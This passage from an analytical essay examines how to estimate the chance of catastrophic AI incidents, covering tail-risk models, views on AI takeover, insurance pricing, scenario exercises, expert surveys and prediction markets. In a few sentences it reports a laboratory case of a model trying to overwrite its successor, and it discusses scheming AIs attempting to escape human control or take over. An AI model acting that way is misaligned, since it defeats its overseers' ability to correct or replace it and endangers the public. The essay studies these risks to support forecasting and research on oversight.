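where the offset η(y) is never negative and shrinks to zero as y grows. If this held, the chance of extreme damage would be nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. Engineers could then limit catastrophic risk by keeping c well below c*, without ever having seen a catastrophe.

The theorem can't hold in this form unless damage is infinite with positive probability. If damage is finite, the chance of damage above y must fall to zero as y grows. But if the offset shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches the chance of exceeding the threshold, which Perrier assumes is positive.

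Perrier's own example also contradicts the shrinking offset. Near the threshold, the harmful state grows as (c − c*)^m, with m = ½ for a fold, a simple kind of tipping point. If damage grows as x^p, then

Y ∝ (c − c*)^(mp), so η(y) = C·y^(1/(mp))

This offset grows with y. If p is 2, for instance, damage is proportional to how far c exceeds the threshold, so it rises from zero without a jump.

In that case, the tail of the parameter c determines the tail of the damage. If c has a power-law tail with exponent a, the damage has one with exponent a/(mp). If c has an upper limit, so does the damage. Perrier recognises that the result requires a suitable distribution of c, so forecasters must already know the tail of c to learn the tail of the damage.

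Perrier also mentions the opposite case, in which x grows without limit, in proportion to (c − c*)^(−m), as c approaches the threshold c* from above. Damage then exceeds y only when c lies in a narrow band just above c*, and the width of this band shrinks as y^(−1/(mp)). Damage therefore has a power-law tail with exponent 1/(mp) for any distribution of c with a positive density at the threshold. This produces a heavy tail from an ordinary parameter, but it requires barely crossing the threshold to do more harm than crossing it by a wide margin. It is hard to think of an AI risk that works this way.

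A simpler statement keeps the useful part of the idea. Suppose ordinary incidents never cause damage above B, and every crossing causes damage of at least D, which is much larger. Then for any y between B and D,

P(Y > y) = P(c ≥ c*)

On a chart of the chance of exceeding each size, this appears as a flat stretch between ordinary harm and catastrophe. Sornette's dragon kings would produce a similar pattern. The height of the flat stretch depends only on c, so even a perfect fit to ordinary incidents would not help estimate it.

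To use this version, someone would have to measure:

- **The control parameter.** Perrier suggests computing power, data, how independently a system acts or the strength of attacks on its safeguards, but leaves the choice open.
- **The threshold.** Nobody can observe it directly before a crossing, unless smaller systems have thresholds that follow a known pattern.
- **The distribution of the parameter.** Companies choose how much computing power to use and keep raising it, so this is not random variation around a fixed level.
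- **The damage after a crossing.** The equation needs at least a lower limit on it.

Small errors in these measurements would greatly change the estimated chance of a crossing. Suppose c follows a bell curve each year and the threshold is five standard deviations above its average. The yearly chance of a crossing is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If the threshold is really four standard deviations above the average, the chance is about 1 in 32,000. If the threshold starts at five but the average rises by one standard deviation a year, the chance reaches 2.3% after three years, with no earlier incidents to show that anything has changed.

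### What each view predicts

The four views differ in the incidents they lead us to expect before a catastrophe.

| View | Incident sizes before a catastrophe | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One power law (Grilo's calculation) | All sizes, with each tenfold rise in deaths making incidents rarer by the same factor | Far too few large incidents for the number of small ones, or one giant incident with nothing in between |
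| Sudden takeover (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Accidents and misuse of any size from weaker AI, but no takeover attempt that nearly succeeds | Serious but failed attempts by highly capable AIs |
| Early failures (titotal) | Failed attacks, clumsy at first and then more damaging | A long period with many capable, scheming AIs and no visible attempt |
| Accumulation (Kasirzadeh) | Many moderate incidents, with similar faults doing more and more harm | Similar shocks doing no more harm than before, with equally fast recovery |

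Data could plausibly settle whether deaths from AI incidents have as heavy a tail as deaths from wars. With an exponent of 0.60, 100 independent incidents with at least ten deaths each should include 1.6 with at least 10,000 deaths, and there is a 20% chance of none. With 300 incidents, the chance of none falls below 1%. A few hundred well-documented incidents of this kind, none with 10,000 deaths, could therefore rule out so heavy a tail. They would not test the sudden-takeover view, which has no implications for the sizes of ordinary accidents.

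Waiting doesn't help much either. If the chance of a takeover within ten years is 6%, there is a 94% chance that ten years will pass without one. Someone who started out thinking that forecast and zero risk equally likely would, after those ten years, still give the forecast a 48% chance of having been right.

The absence of failed attacks is more informative, but only to forecasters who would expect to see some if capable AIs wanted to take over. Suppose two forecasters agree on every recorded incident, and both start with a 50% chance that capable AIs want to take over. The first thinks such AIs would have a 90% chance of making a visible failed attempt by some date. If none has happened by then, the first forecaster's estimate falls from 50% to 9%. The second puts the chance of a visible failed attempt at only 5%, as someone closer to Yudkowsky and Soares might, so the second forecaster's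 estimate falls only to 49%.

Records of AIs' attempts to escape human control would help more than records of deaths, because a death toll of zero could mean that an AI never tried or that it tried and nearly succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares already count several laboratory results as warnings, including an OpenAI model that tried to overwrite its successor. They acknowledge that others dismiss such behaviour as rare, contrived or role play. Tests of how often models make such attempts under realistic conditions, and how far they get, could show whether more capable models fail less visibly or try less often.

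## How insurers and prediction markets estimate unprecedented AI losses

Insurers must set prices and payout limits before they sell a policy, so they can't wait for a long record of AI disasters. Many already carry the risk without having priced it, because policies for professional liability or cyberattacks often don't mention AI, even to exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight, was silent in March 2026.

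### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Trout and colleagues built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use, from sources such as incident databases, lawsuits, message counts and business spending on AI. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The result held up in several sensitivity tests, but they consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. Reporting biases in incident databases also affect the result.

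However, an insurer pays for the total number of incidents, which still quadrupled. Trout and colleagues also think the largest losses are rising. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions.

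These cases are weak evidence of a heavier tail because, by Yang's formula, if incidents double every year, about half of all years will bring a new worst case even if the tail stays the same. A better reason to expect larger losses is that agents can now move money and change software, so their mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer.

### What a heavy tail costs an insurer

Insurers need premiums to cover the average year's claims and capital to cover a bad year. The standard rule is to hold enough capital that claims have only a small, chosen probability of exceeding premiums plus capital. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies this rule to software subscriptions.

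Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 independent policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim per year and an average loss of $1 million per claim. It expects losses of $100 million a year. The table shows roughly how much capital it needs to keep the chance of running out of money at 1 in 200, if premiums equal the expected payouts.

| Size of losses | Capital for 10,000 policies | Capital for 1 million policies |
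|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $39 million | $370 million |
| Power law, alpha of 1.5 | $245 million | $5.3 billion |
| Same power law, payouts limited to $10 million each | $43 million | $380 million |

The small insurer needs six times as much capital under the power law as under the exponential, and the large one needs 14 times as much, although the average loss is the same. With a hundred times as many policies, capital per policy falls by 90% under the exponential but only 78% under the power law. If alpha is 1 or less, it doesn't fall at all, which is the case Trout and colleagues have in mind when they warn that diversification could fail entirely.

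A payout limit solves most of the insurer's problem, but in this example it leaves customers with 12% of the expected losses. Those losses all come from the largest incidents, the ones customers most need insurance for.

The table also assumes that claims are independent. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. If a defect affected 1,000 of the 10,000 policies, it would cost $1 billion at the average loss, ten times the insurer's expected losses for the year. Selling more policies would only increase that loss. Visavadia (2026), in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*, reports that the insurance broker Aon has given a similar warning about failures at major technology providers.

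Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such shared failures for now. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none above that, where governments would have to step in. For comparison, they put US losses from the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion.

### Exclusions and missing claims data

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI more broadly from their policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy enough insurance for its potential lawsuits, and notes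 that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

Both silent coverage and exclusions keep insurers from building a history of AI losses. An exclusion may leave no claim to record, while under silent coverage an insurer may record an AI failure as an ordinary cyber or liability claim. Allianz Commercial said in November that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because AI failures can be recorded under these other categories (Rosanes, 2026, in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

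Even a good loss history would soon be out of date, because the tasks that agents can complete keep getting longer. Trout and colleagues therefore propose basing a policy's price partly on tests of the customer's AI system and its safeguards, and on how much the customer uses the system, with an extra charge for shared failures. The tests can be repeated every few months, but like the elicitation probabilities in the experiments on language models, they measure how often a system fails and provide little information about what the worst failure would cost.

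### Scenarios in place of loss records

Terrorism insurers have faced the same lack of data. In a 2024 exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, insurers had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a wind that carried the caesium about 10 kilometres to the northeast. The estimates covered property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs in the affected area.

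*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for AI, intended to identify and price catastrophes that nobody has yet imagined. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. Underwriters, working independently of the writers, then estimate the probability and cost of each one. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new scenarios.

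Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate. If N(t) of them have happened by time t, with losses Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The expected loss per year is the yearly rate times the average loss. Suppose underwriters give a long outage at a leading AI provider a 2% yearly chance and a cost of $20 billion, and an AI-assisted attack on a power grid a 0.5% chance and a cost of $60 billion. Together these give an expected loss of $700 million a year. If they then add a third catastrophe with a 0.1% chance and a cost of $1 trillion, the total rises to $1.7 billion, with more than half coming from a scenario missing from the first estimate.

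Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process can also calm exaggerated fears, because a vague worry may look less likely once someone has to write down each step. Underwriters still have the difficult task of estimating the probability of the whole class of attacks that a scenario represents, because the probability of a bomb at one street corner at 11 a.m. on one particular Tuesday is practically zero. The Atlanta exercise avoided this problem by requiring only an estimate of the loss if the bomb went off.

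That loss estimate could draw on good data because insurers know which buildings and employers they cover in Atlanta. For an AI scenario, insurers need to know which customers depend on which model, and Trout and colleagues say many insurers have not asked their customers.

### Lookalike distributions

Another approach is to borrow loss data from a similar system that does not use AI. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the result a lookalike distribution. An analyst who wants to model a warehouse robot controlled by AI, for example, could start from the record of conventional robots. To allow for new kinds of failure, the analyst mixes in a small probability ε of an extreme loss from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the generalized Pareto:

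F_AI(x) = (1 − ε)·F(x) + ε·F_Z(x)

Here F(x) is the chance that a conventional system's loss is no larger than x, and F_Z(x) is the corresponding chance for an extreme failure. Perrier suggests that experts choose ε and the shape parameter xi and revise them as data on the AI system arrive.

Suppose the costs of incidents with the conventional system follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of $100,000 and a median of $50,000. The probability that an incident costs at least $100 million is then about 1 in 19 billion. The table adds extreme failures with a scale of $1 million.

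| Chance of an extreme failure (ε) | Shape (ξ) | Average loss | Chance of a loss of at least $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.3 | $103,000 | 1 in 47 million |
| 0.2% | 0.6 | $105,000 | 1 in 470,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.9 | $120,000 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 2% | 0.3 | $127,000 | 1 in 4.7 million |
| 2% | 0.6 | $148,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 2% | 0.9 | $298,000 | 1 in 7,500 |

The chance of a $100 million loss varies by a factor of about 6,000, entirely because of the two numbers the experts chose. Doubling every loss in the conventional data would raise the figures in the last column by at most about 10%. The $1 million scale is a third choice, and the data on conventional systems can't determine it either.

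New data would correct an error in ε much sooner than an error in ξ. Among 500 AI incidents, an ε of 0.2% implies one extreme failure and an ε of 2% implies ten, so investigators who could recognise extreme failures would soon know which value was closer. But ten extreme failures would still leave a standard error of about 0.5 on ξ, too large to distinguish 0.3 from 0.9 reliably.

As an example, Perrier simulates a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. AI makes each step better on average but adds a small chance of extreme failure, about 2% for forecasting and picking. In one version of the simulation, using AI for all three steps reduces the average cost or delay from 13.0 to 11.8 units but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In a second version, which links the steps differently, AI raises the overall average from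 39.6 to 43.9 and the average of the worst 5% from 130 to 211.

The example also shows how easily a judgement can go wrong. Perrier describes the rare forecasting errors as large, but they average only 3.7 under the chosen distribution, while the ordinary errors average about 8 in absolute size. The "extreme" failures are therefore usually smaller than the normal ones.

### What forecasters expect

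Forecasters can estimate the probability directly, without a loss model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

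Experts and superforecasters also thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

The experts' answers imply a very heavy tail. They put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If deaths followed the power law for wars, with a tail exponent of 0.60, a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths would imply only about a 0.005% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. The experts' figures are 200 to 1,000 times higher. They may believe, as Dickens does, that the worst catastrophes would have a different cause from ordinary accidents.

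Another group of experts, surveyed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave even more alarming answers. They judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. But they surely overlap, and the definition of catastrophe includes harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, so the two surveys are not directly comparable.

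### The market on $1 billion or 100 lives

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* asks about an incident that costs $1 billion or 100 lives, and its rules are fairly detailed:

- A single event must cause at least $1 billion in damage, with each death counted as $10 million.
- The event must result directly from an AI system's decisions, actions or output, and must not have happened without AI.
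- The system must be a sufficiently advanced AI model, which rules out ordinary software bugs and narrow tools such as speech recognition.
- Falls in a company's share price after bad publicity don't count, and neither do brief market crashes.
- If a person plans the disaster and uses AI only as an assistant, it doesn't count. If a person merely tells an AI to cause a disaster and the AI does the planning, it does.

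The person who created the market decides the outcome and has promised not to bet on it. If a year has only borderline cases, that year's question is cancelled.

The table gives prices from 2025, when about 70 people had traded. These prices reflect what traders expected before the events of 2026.

| Incident by the end of | July 2025 | Late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% |
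| 2027 | 45% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% |

The July prices on Manifold implied that if no incident had happened by the end of 2028, the chance of one would be 4% in 2029 and 36% in 2030. Such a jump is hard to justify, and the most likely explanation is too little trading. By October, these figures were 17% and 24%.

The market's 71% by 2030 is also far above the expert survey's 16% by 2031. Any event with 100 deaths would count for both, so if the traders and experts agreed about the risk, most of the gap would have to come from incidents that kill fewer than 100 people and cost between about $1 billion and $100 billion. A large cyberattack or outage could fit that description, but such incidents seem unlikely to explain a gap of 55 percentage points, so the two groups probably disagree about the risk.

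Markets on narrower questions have even fewer traders. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers uncontrolled AI behaviour that causes more than $100 million in damage in 2026. It stood at 25% in May, with 26 traders. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* covers companies worth over $10 billion that are harmed by their own agents. It stood at 21% in April.

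Prediction market prices carry little information about the risk of extinction. The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck points out that nobody who correctly bets on extinction can collect the winnings. He instead created markets on smaller death tolls, reasoning that other kinds of disaster follow a power law.

### How such questions have resolved

Two questions about AI cyberattacks on the forecasting site Metaculus have resolved No. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack before 2025, and its 84 forecasters gave this about a 1% chance. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) had the same deadline, and its 132 forecasters ended at 0.4%.

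The forecasters were right, but two results can't show that their probabilities were accurate. If the events were independent and each really had a 20% chance, both questions would still have resolved No 64% of the time.

Future questions may be harder to settle. The strike on the school in Minab killed about 120 children, which counts as $1.2 billion under the Manifold rules. An unintended strike by AI-led military hardware qualifies under those rules if it would not have happened under manual direction. Public evidence has not established what role AI played in Minab, so it is unclear whether that strike qualifies. Traders therefore have to predict both the disasters and how the market's creator will rule on them.

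### How much comes from data

All these approaches use some data, but mostly for the ordinary part of the problem.

| Approach | What data supply | What judgement supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing from tests | How often a system fails, and how much customers use it | The cost of the worst failures, and the chance that many customers fail together |
| Scenarios | The value of what a described event would damage | The list of events and their probabilities |
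| Lookalike distributions | Ordinary losses | The frequency, scale and shape of extreme losses |
| Expert surveys | Background for the forecasters | The probability itself |
| Prediction markets | Background for the traders, and a score once questions resolve | The price, and the ruling on doubtful cases |

How much an estimate relies on judgement depends on the question as well as the method. In the lookalike example with an ε of 2% and a ξ of 0.6, conventional incidents contribute $98,000 of the $148,000 average loss, or about two-thirds, but almost nothing to the chance of a $100 million loss. An insurer that limits payouts can therefore rely on data much more than one that covers losses of any size.

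Expert forecasts can also draw on past data when a long series exists. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At the same growth rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected losses that year of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so they expect growth to slow even in the rapid case. Readers can check that judgement against a new figure every year.
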